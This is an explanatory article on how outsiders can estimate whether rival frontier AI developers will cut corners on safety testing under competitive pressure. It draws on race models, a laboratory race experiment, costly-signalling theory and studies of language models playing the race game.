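# Inferring the risk appetite and intentions of rival AI developers from public signals

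## What is being estimated and from what

Inferring a rival AI developer's risk appetite and intentions from public signals means estimating how that developer will treat safety, using only evidence available to outsiders. A developer here is any private or state-run organisation that builds frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Companies use these estimates when deciding how long to test a model before release, and governments use them when deciding whether to regulate their own industry or speed it up.

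Suppose a company has trained a new model and planned two months of safety tests, which would show, among other things, whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Three weeks in, the company hears that a rival will release a comparable model within the month. It can finish the tests and perhaps lose customers, or it can release now. Much depends on the rival. If the rival is running similar tests and would delay its own release over a bad result, waiting is fairly cheap, and the two companies might even agree to wait. If the rival will release whatever its tests find, waiting costs more and protects the public less, since one poorly tested model will be in use either way. (Two are still worse than one, so this is a weaker excuse than it sounds.)

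*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one developer announces a breakthrough, competitors rush out their own releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, countries may face a similar trade-off, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable safety measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that expectations about competitors may lead even developers who value safety to deploy earlier and evaluate less. Because developers can act on these expectations whether or not they are correct, a mistaken estimate can itself cause harm. A company that wrongly believes its rival is reckless may drop its own tests, which gives the rival a reason to do the same if it finds out. A company that mistakes a reckless rival for a careful one may let the developer least fit to lead take the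 lead.

### Capability, risk appetite, intention and behaviour

Someone who calls a rival "dangerous" may mean any of four different things.

*Capability* is what a developer can do. The word usually refers to how strong a model the developer can train and how soon, but it also covers how much safety testing it has the staff and computing power to do. A small developer that publishes no results on biological misuse may employ nobody who can run the test.

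*Risk appetite* is how much risk of harm an actor is consistently willing to accept for a given gain. The glossary entry *Risk Appetite* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it for organisations as the types and amount of risk that one is "willing to accept in its pursuit of value". This definition doesn't specify who bears the risk. Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a developer can be much less cautious about risks to others than about risks to its own business.

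*Intention* is what an actor plans to do, including what it plans to do if circumstances change. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how states read their adversaries, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) distinguishes intentions from motives, the reasons behind the plans. She describes "opportunistic" states, which do not actively seek to change the balance of power but may have contingent plans to do so, and which hold back while they expect to lose too much by acting. An AI developer could similarly keep every safety promise today but have already decided to drop its tests if a rival gets six months ahead. Until that happens, its conduct looks like that of a developer that would keep testing, so the useful question about a rival is nearly always what it would do if circumstances changed.

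*Behaviour* is what the developer does, and it is what affects other people. It depends on the developer's circumstances as well as its character. An especially important circumstance here is race position, which is how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals.

A fifth factor is how risky the developer thinks the action is, which affects how its appetite translates into behaviour. Holzmeister, Huber and Palan (2021), in *A critical perspective on the conceptualization of risk*, object that economists have long used risk-taking behaviour as a stand-in for risk preference, which assumes that preference alone drives behaviour. They point instead to a model by Nosić and Weber in which risk-taking depends on perceived returns, perceived risk and risk preference.

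A toy version shows how far character and conduct can come apart. Let each developer skip the rest of a safety test if

$$G > w \times p$$

where $G$ is what it expects to gain by releasing early, $p$ is its own estimate of the chance that skipping the test lets a serious harm through, and $w$ is how heavily it weighs that harm, in the same units as the gain. A small risk appetite means a large $w$. All the numbers that follow are invented.

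In this example, a cautious developer has $w = 100$ and a bold one has $w = 30$. The cautious developer's engineers think the model is almost certainly fine, so $p$ is 1% and the expected harm is 1. A rival is about to release, which puts $G$ at 3, so the developer skips the test. An early result has worried the bold developer's engineers, so $p$ is 5% and the expected harm is 1.5. No rival is close, so $G$ is only 1 and the developer finishes the test. If $p$ were 2% and $G$ were 1 for both, the cautious developer would face an expected harm of 2 and finish the test, while the bold one would face 0.6 and skip it. Appetite affects the decision, but an outsider can detect it only by comparing developers under similar conditions or by knowing the conditions well.

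Some evidence suggests that perception of risk often matters more than appetite for it. In *Personality and risk taking*, Weber (2001) reviewed research on individuals and concluded that people differ more, and more systematically, in how much risk they perceive than in how willing they are to take on the risk they perceive. Whether this carries over to organisations is uncertain. If it does, many developers that look reckless simply believe their models are harmless, and evidence of danger might change their minds where a fine would not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe a laboratory game that imitated an AI race, in which players' measured risk preferences did not significantly predict who chose the unsafe option.

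### What counts as cutting corners

Since nobody outside can observe appetite or intention directly, the estimate needs a target that people can check. Cutting corners on safety means skipping, shortening or weakening a safety measure that the developer itself or informed observers held to be needed. Four acts fit the definition and leave public traces:

- The developer releases a model before it has finished the tests that its own policy requires.
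- It weakens a threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which it had said extra safeguards would begin.
- It releases a model without the safety report that normally goes with one, or publishes the report long afterwards.
- It gives outside testers less time with a model than before, or a more restricted version, or no access at all.

The phrase "held to be needed" fixes the standard before the developer acts, so the developer cannot excuse a dropped test by deciding afterwards that the test was pointless. The definition includes informed observers because otherwise a developer that promises nothing could never count as cutting corners. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a developer weakens a threshold because new research showed the old one was badly placed, or replaces a slow test with a quicker one that works as well. Observers do better to record the change first and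 debate the reason separately.

An analyst can use these acts to replace "Is this rival reckless?" with a more specific question, such as "If a competitor releases a stronger model this year, will this developer release its next model before finishing the tests its policy requires?" This question specifies a condition, an act and a period, and people can usually find out later whether the answer was right.

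### Who makes the estimate, and what they can see

Governments can demand documents from developers under their jurisdiction, and some have intelligence services that can investigate developers elsewhere. Safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, may get access to a model before release, but they learn much more about the model than about the developer's internal debate over releasing it. Rival companies use each other's products, hire each other's staff and talk to the same suppliers. They also have the most to gain from concluding that a rival is reckless, because they can use that to justify moving faster themselves. Investors see accounts and business plans. Members of the public have the product, the press, and whatever the developer chooses to publish.

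These observers also hear from one another. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, individual workers, governments, universities and think tanks as a single system through which signals travel. Observers who agree may therefore be relying on the same source, such as one former employee.

Outsiders also get their information late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag. In the model, a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. Outsiders probably learn about safety conduct with a similar delay. If a developer drops a test in March, they may not notice the gap in its safety report until June, if at all.

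The public evidence falls into six kinds.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Usual trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, including safety frameworks (published rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards) | What the developer has promised, and on what conditions | The developer can rewrite a promise before it falls due |
| Releases | Whether tests and reports came before the launch | Outsiders know the launch date but rarely the test dates |
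| Incidents | How well safeguards held, and how fast the developer admitted a failure | Candid developers look worse than secretive ones |
| Staff moves | Whether safety staff are gaining influence or leaving | People leave for many reasons and may not be free to give them |
| Lobbying | Which binding rules the developer backs or fights | A trade association can do the fighting |
| Leaders' speech | What the people in charge believe about risk and about rivals | Leaders choose their words for an audience |

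### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Some of this evidence exists because the developer wants people to see it. A signal is a statement or action meant to change what others believe about the sender. An index is a behaviour or trait that observers treat as evidence because they think it is hard to manipulate. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* credits the distinction to a 1970 book by Jervis, a political scientist. A published pledge to test every model is a signal. A run of resignations from the testing team is more like an index, since few developers would arrange one for show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a simpler example of information sent unintentionally, in which a wolf sees an injured deer limping and learns that it will be easy prey.

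What counts as an index depends on the observer's theory. In Yarhi-Milo's example, officials who believe that governments start conflicts abroad to distract from trouble at home will read social unrest in another country as a warning of aggression, while officials who reject that theory will consider it an unreliable indicator. Similarly, the size of a developer's safety team is an index of care only to someone who thinks that care determines team size. A developer that learns observers are counting can also inflate the number by giving a few engineers a new job title.

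Cheap talk is a statement that is no harder to make when it is false than when it is true. It can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer who wants to match an applicant to either a demanding job or an easy one, when only the applicant knows her ability. If a low-ability applicant gets a payoff of 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job gives her 2, perhaps because it pays better and nobody checks the work closely, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

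A developer asked whether it takes safety seriously is usually in the position of that second applicant. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics its type, and here the types are careful and reckless. Both types want regulators and customers to think they are careful, so both say yes. The same developer may be believable when it tells a safety institute how to get its model running for a test, because both want the test to work. When the motive to mislead is strong, observers look for a costly signal, one that an actor of the wrong type would lose too much by sending. That loss is hard to judge from outside. The think tank CSET warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments.

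### How evidence should move a belief

Two numbers determine how a piece of evidence changes a belief. The prior is the probability that an observer assigns to a claim before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% prior that a developer would cut corners under pressure, and the developer then releases a model without a safety report. The observer estimates that 60% of developers who would cut corners under pressure would release a model without a safety report in a given year, and that 20% of other developers would too, because of disorganization or overwork. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

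Of 100 developers like this one, 30 would cut corners, and 18 of those would leave out a report. Of the other 70, 14 would also leave one out. Corner-cutters therefore make up 18 of the 32 developers with a missing report, or about 56%. One missing report moves the claim from rather unlikely to slightly more likely than not, which is far from settling it.

The same calculation shows why it makes sense to ignore statements that any developer could easily make. If 95% of careful developers and 95% of reckless ones would have their chief executive give a speech calling safety the company's first priority, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 30%.

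Observers with different priors will reach different conclusions from the same evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began at 10% moves to 25%, and someone who began at 60% moves to about 82%. Observers often disagree about the ratio too. Yarhi-Milo expects officials who already distrust an adversary to explain away even a costly reassuring act, for instance as an attempt to deceive them, which amounts to giving that act a likelihood ratio near 1. The two likelihoods in the calculation above, 60% and 20%, are also judgements, and an observer who thinks that busy companies of every sort publish their reports late would put them much closer together.

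## How far pressure, rather than character, explains unsafe choices

The missing-report calculation treated willingness to cut corners under pressure as a permanent trait that some developers have and others lack, which may be wrong. If nearly every developer drops tests only when a rival is close, an observer should study the state of the race and will learn little more from a company's culture. Culture matters a good deal if developers in the same position behave very differently. Anyone making an estimate must therefore first decide how much of a developer's conduct to attribute to a lasting disposition and how much to its circumstances.

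### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known formal model that leaves character out almost entirely. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' safety makes no difference because they never finish.

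A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, $e$, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader chooses safety $s_L$, the follower can do one of two things:

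- It can hold back. The leader wins, and the follower expects $(1 - e)s_L$.
- It can overtake. To close the gap it must cut its own safety to just below $s_L - \Delta$. It then wins, and expects about $s_L - \Delta$.

Overtaking pays if $s_L - \Delta > (1 - e)s_L$, which simplifies to $s_L > \Delta / e$. The leader therefore stops at that point, or at complete safety if it gets there first:

$$s_L = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

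With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it holds back and about 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of about 0.4 instead of 0.3. At an enmity of 1, with the same lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

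*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) extends this model to races between states in which luck plays a part. Without luck, the extended model gives the same safety level for the leader as the original. It also gives the follower's safety level, which is $1 - e$ times the leader's.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety |
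|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In every row, the two teams have the same aversion to disaster and the same aversion to losing, but the follower always takes fewer precautions. An outsider who ignored race position would call the follower more reckless. The outsider also can't infer a team's lead and enmity from its conduct alone. A leader with a safety of 0.4 might have a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, or a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1.

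Enmity is the only part of the model that could reflect something like character. A team may hate losing because its founders are competitive, or because it believes the rival would misuse the technology. But every team in the model has the same enmity, so the model can't show that character is unimportant. It does show that pressure alone would be enough to produce very unsafe conduct, if developers reason roughly as the model assumes.

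The model also implies that publishing estimates of who is ahead can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. According to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each knows both, because teams that discover they are nearly tied drop almost all their precautions. At lower enmity, it can be safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own.

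### When a small lead does not settle the race

In that model the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a probability. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.2 in $k$ wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1, 73% if $m$ is 5 and 88% if $m$ is 10. In an indecisive race a state that drops its precautions gains very little, so both states keep them. As decisiveness rises, so generally does the danger. When the states know each other's capabilities, the proof covers only the two extremes. In simulations of the cases between, risk climbs steeply and then eases slightly once $m$ passes about 20.

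A state that learns it is far behind may give up and develop safely, while a state that learns it is close may take more risks. The second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than secrecy when $m$ is above about 6.

The pressure on an AI developer depends on what it thinks a lead is worth. A company believes it is in a decisive race if it expects that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead permanently. If it instead expects customers to keep switching between similar products, it doesn't see the race as decisive and has less reason to skip a test to launch three weeks earlier. Companies often reveal these beliefs in interviews and investor documents. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that actors who expect rapid, certain progress probably see the race as decisive.

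The pressure on a developer also depends on where it believes it stands in the race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, and a missile build-up is only loosely comparable to a skipped safety check. But the case does show that an outsider who knows the true state of a race can still misjudge the pressure on a participant who doesn't.

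Two of their extensions bring the model closer to commercial AI. In the first, the loser also tests its technology and can cause a disaster, much as a second-placed AI company still releases its model. Each side then gets less benefit from its own care, because the other could still cause a disaster, so both take fewer precautions. The second lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less takes fewer precautions, and a careful opponent responds by lowering its own safety.

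A careful developer's conduct partly reflects its rival's character. Polborn (2025) models an extreme case in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. They all end up choosing the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. An observer of such a race could not tell the careful players from the reckless one by their behaviour.

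### More rivals, and racing at a loss

The number of competitors seems like an easy measure of pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

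Other models differ on whether more rivals increase the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, the dangerous step is from one competitor to two, and further players make everyone less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams always add danger when teams know everyone's capability or know nobody's, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win. The number of rivals is therefore a poor measure of pressure unless the observer also knows what the rivals know about capabilities and what they are competing over.

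Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value; below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains, in an account of the work by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 10, a safe win by another firm at 0, and a catastrophe at −100. If it stays out, its rivals carry on and the chance of catastrophe is 15%, so its expected value is −15. If it joins, the extra competition raises that chance to 18%, and it wins half of the races that end safely, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −13.9. Joining is the better choice for the firm, even though it makes catastrophe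 more likely. Yet even a firm certain to win every race that ends safely would have a negative expected value, 8.2 − 18 = −9.8. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of investment timing, which normally predicts that investors facing extreme uncertainty will wait.

When the head of an AI company warns that the technology might kill everyone and then raises billions to build it, that doesn't prove the speaker is lying or likes taking risks. The same competitive pressure can make a firm want rules that bind all its competitors, though whether its calls for regulation are sincere is a separate question.

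In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A developer that is rushing today might therefore be quick to slow down if a rival did so first, but observers couldn't tell this from its present conduct. The effect of new funding on safety is also hard to judge, because more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

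Caution can come from circumstances as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that care only about profit both pause when they are level and only slightly past the point where AI becomes dangerous, but race once they are far past it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature releases but can also make firms hold back to free-ride on their rivals' experiments, so a developer that waits may be letting others discover the problems.

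### What people did in a laboratory race

All of this is theory and assumes that players calculate well. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers some direct evidence of what people do. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. To measure risk preference, they first had each person choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units of play money to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Each person then played a race against another participant, with both acting as technology companies.

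In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

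Only players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. For example, a player in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held up. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates were 56.4% and 55.8%, respectively. They also expected the gamble choices to predict who would play Unsafe, but they did not. People who had picked riskier gambles were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, a difference that chance could easily explain.

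After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10% group, where Unsafe play was higher, at 64%. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the summary statistics and the regressions both show more Unsafe play at 10%.) Danger therefore seems to have had some effect, though much less than theory suggests. The researchers also analyzed a simplified version of the game in which strategies spread according to their payoffs. They found that always playing Unsafe does best at 10%. At 60% the best strategy starts Unsafe and then copies the opponent, and at 90% it starts Safe and then copies.

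The results about pressure come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after the planned ones had failed. They cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. Exploratory findings are more likely to be flukes, because researchers can try many analyses and tend to report the interesting ones. The three findings also differ a lot in strength.

The opponent's last move had the clearest association with a player's choice. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe, enough to raise an even chance to about 70%. In the mixed-effects regression that the researchers had specified in advance to test risk preference, the multiplier was only about 1.3 for a player whose own last move was Safe, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). That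 regression gives each pair its own baseline, so two generally unsafe players are less likely to look as if they are provoking each other. Some of the apparent retaliation may come from such pairs.

*Race position* gave the paper its title, but the evidence for its effect is the weakest. In the most detailed regression, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just played Safe ($p = 0.048$). The result was no longer significant without the first-round choice in the regression ($p = 0.113$), and in two simpler regressions the leaders were, if anything, slightly more inclined to play Unsafe. The direction also reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

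In the simplest regression, players who chose Unsafe in the first round had about a third higher odds of choosing it again later. In the fullest regression, their odds were about a quarter higher, a difference no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. This is evidence against pressure as the only explanation. At the start of the first round nobody is ahead and nobody has provoked anyone, so the choice must come from something the player brought to the game, whether temperament or a reading of the rules.

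This experiment has another weakness as evidence that pressure matters more than character. The researchers varied only the danger, so every player had a rival and the same incentive to beat that rival. To measure the effect of competition, they would have needed a comparison group that played without a rival or for a much smaller prize.

The results are also hard to apply to companies. The players were individuals spending about 20 minutes on a task for a few pounds, and 44% of those analysed were South African. They saw their opponent's moves and accumulated risk perfectly, which no AI developer can. They had no safety team to overrule, no regulator and no reputation to lose. An Unsafe choice could cost the opponent some pay and perhaps the prize, but the risk of a setback fell only on the player who made the choice, whereas the harm from a badly tested AI model may fall mostly on people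 outside the company. The experiment makes it more plausible that when one developer visibly cuts corners, its rivals do too, but it doesn't measure how often that happens among AI companies.

### Whether appetite for risk is a stable trait

The failure of the gamble task may be evidence against gamble tasks rather than against character as an explanation for unsafe choices. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have a general appetite for risk. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale*, asked American students how likely they were to do risky things in five areas of life: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The students were not consistently bold or cautious across the five. Differences between areas were associated more with how much danger and benefit the students saw in each activity than with their attitude to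 the danger they saw.

In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni, Mata and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of the participants after six months. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking corresponded only weakly to their choices in laboratory gambles. But the self-reports, together with real habits such as smoking, pointed to a general factor that was highly stable over the six months, alongside narrower tendencies in particular areas.

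On this evidence, people probably do have a lasting appetite for risk, but one choice among six gambles measures it poorly. A null result from such a task is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether a better measure, such as a record of past conduct, would have predicted play in the race.

Nobody has done the equivalent work on AI developers, and a company's board can change much faster than a person's temperament. The finding about separate areas still seems a sensible warning. A developer that takes huge financial gambles may be meticulous about biological weapons, and one that tests carefully for weapons risks may give little thought to how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers, so observers should look for past conduct in the same area they are trying to predict. Evidence about individual leaders, whose traits need separate treatment, has the same limitation.

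### Language models as stand-ins for rivals

Analysts can't experiment on real companies, and if they have a language model play the rival instead, the simulated industry will look cautious or reckless depending on which model they use. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

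GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but players with similar averages can play very differently. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. The humans displayed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two. A simulation built on one model would therefore tend to produce the same few histories repeatedly, and the analyst might mistake this repetition for a reason to be confident in them.

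The instructions given to the model matter even more. Pham and colleagues described the executive each model was playing as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among the humans, measured risk preference had almost no correlation with Unsafe play ($r = -0.015$). If an analyst writes "you run an aggressive company that hates to lose" and the model then cuts corners, the analyst has learned only that the model follows instructions, because the rival's aggressiveness was an assumption written into the prompt.

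Some models may also have lost track of the game. The researchers audited one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time. Today's much stronger models would probably do better, but better arithmetic wouldn't fix the problem with the instructions.

In their races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano without a personality description chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, as the fear of falling behind would suggest. With a bold description, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading or tied (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Unsafe moves cover more ground, so players who choose them often end up in front. Similarly, an AI developer may be ahead because it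 skipped tests, in which case an observer who assumed that its lead had made it careful would be wrong.

All these uses rely on a simulation for a number. It is safer to use models to generate moves the analyst hadn't thought of, and then look for real evidence about each one.

### Asking about a response

The models show that pressure alone could produce unsafe conduct, and the experiment is weak evidence that people respond to a rival's moves. Neither measures how much unsafe conduct is due to pressure and how much to character. An observer can do without that measurement by asking whether a developer will do X within six months if a rival releases a clearly stronger model.

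Each part of the question needs a precise definition before anyone estimates a probability. "Clearly stronger" might mean ahead by an agreed margin on most of a named list of tests, so that the judgment doesn't depend on the developer's own marketing. X should be one observable act, such as releasing a model without the safety report that the developer's policy promises. Six months is long enough for most developers to release something. Within a few weeks, the answer would nearly always be no, whatever the developer was like.

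It also helps to estimate how a developer would act if no rival pulled ahead. Suppose an observer thinks developer A has a 10% chance of making a particular unsafe choice without a stronger rival model and a 40% chance with one, while developer B has a 30% chance either way. If a stronger rival model has a 60% chance of appearing, A's overall chance is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%, almost the same as B's. A single overall forecast for each developer would hide a difference that matters a great deal to a government choosing a policy. An agreement that eased the race would make A safer but wouldn't affect B, which would need rules or inspections instead.

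The gap between 10% and 40% may have a cause other than the rival's release. New chips might let both companies train stronger models in the same season, and the rush to use those chips might cause both the rival's launch and the missing report. To judge whether the rival's move caused the lapse, an observer should check whether the developer had already fixed its release date when the rival announced. Conditional forecasts also have a limit. If no rival releases anything, observers learn nothing from a forecast about a rival's release about how the developer responds to pressure. Asking about several developers and several kinds of pressure, such as a funding shortage or a government's demand for quick delivery, makes it more likely that some of the conditions will come true.

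The question should also refer to the developer's safety policy as it stood on the day the question was asked. Otherwise, a developer that deleted the requirement in month two and skipped the report in month four would count as having kept its word.

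## Telling informative signals from cheap ones

Until a rival releases that stronger model, an observer can predict a developer's response only from what the developer says and does now. As with the missing safety report, an action is informative only if careful and reckless developers would take it at different rates.

An action can be informative even if many careful developers would refuse it. If 60% of careful developers and 10% of reckless ones would let outsiders block a release, doing so raises the odds that a developer is careful sixfold. When nearly every developer takes a step, skipping it is more informative than taking it. If 90% of careful developers and 85% of reckless ones would publish a page of safety principles, publishing one barely changes the odds, but failing to do so multiplies the odds of recklessness by 1.5 (15% divided by 10%).

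These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The theory of costly signalling is an attempt to work out from the two types' incentives which actions they would choose differently.

### How a cost can separate careful from reckless

The employer in Farrell and Rabin's example couldn't rely on applicants' claims about their own ability. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an employer could infer ability from a degree, even if the course teaches nothing useful. Able people must find the degree easier to earn, and the job must be worth the effort for them but not for less able applicants.

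Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to states and compared two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilize troops, or tie their hands, by making the threat so publicly that voters will punish a retreat. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, credits the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on it in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal, but real leaders sometimes do, which Fearon acknowledges as a puzzle.

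*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) revisits why governments constantly send cheap signals, a related puzzle that Jervis raised in 1970. President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, were cheap and barely improved the American military position, so the Soviet Union had reason to discount them.

Most of this work concerns threats, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd applied costly signals to reassurance, in which a state tries to show that it is not dangerous. A peaceful state might make a concession that an aggressive one would avoid because it would leave that state too vulnerable. A developer trying to prove that it is careful is in a similar position.

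For an action to separate the two types completely, the benefit of being believed must exceed the careful type's cost and fall short of the reckless type's cost:

$$C_{\text{careful}} < B < C_{\text{reckless}}$$

Suppose that delaying a release by two months to finish safety tests costs a careful developer 20 and a reckless one 60. The careful developer loses less because it values what the tests might find, while the reckless one considers only lost sales. If regulators and customers provide a benefit worth 40 to a developer they believe is careful, the careful developer gains 20 by delaying and the reckless one would lose 20. Only the careful developer delays, so an observer can tell them apart.

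At a benefit of 80, the careful developer gains 60 by delaying and the reckless one gains 20, so both delay. At a benefit of 10, neither delays. In both cases, the observer learns nothing about which developer is careful. A government that offers a valuable contract to any developer that delays may therefore get more testing but less information about who would test without the contract.

Real developers of the same type have different costs of delaying a release, so a delay rarely separates careful developers from reckless ones completely. Suppose careful developers' costs are spread evenly between 5 and 35, and reckless ones' between 30 and 90. If the benefit of delaying is 40, every careful developer delays and so does one-sixth of the reckless ones. An observer who started with a 30% probability that a developer was reckless should lower it to about 7% after seeing a delay. If the benefit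 is 80, five-sixths of the reckless developers delay too, and the observer should lower the probability only to about 26%.

The trait that the observer wants to detect must also be the reason that some developers lose more than others by sending the signal. A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals loses little from a two-month delay, whether or not it is careful, while a careful developer that is short of cash might not survive one.

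Outsiders usually can't see how much the sender gave up either, and the sender has a reason to exaggerate it. CSET's 2023 report on AI and costly signals included a case study of language-model releases, which treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a signal of restraint. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the decision lost it the lead in consumer AI. That may well be true, but a developer's claim that it gave up a lot is itself cheap talk. An observer would want independent evidence that the model was ready and that an earlier launch would have won customers.

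### Four kinds of cost

Quek sorts costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Fearon's two mechanisms cover only two of the four combinations. CSET applied all four to AI, and the examples in this table come from its report.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | AI example |
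|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | None | Continued accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
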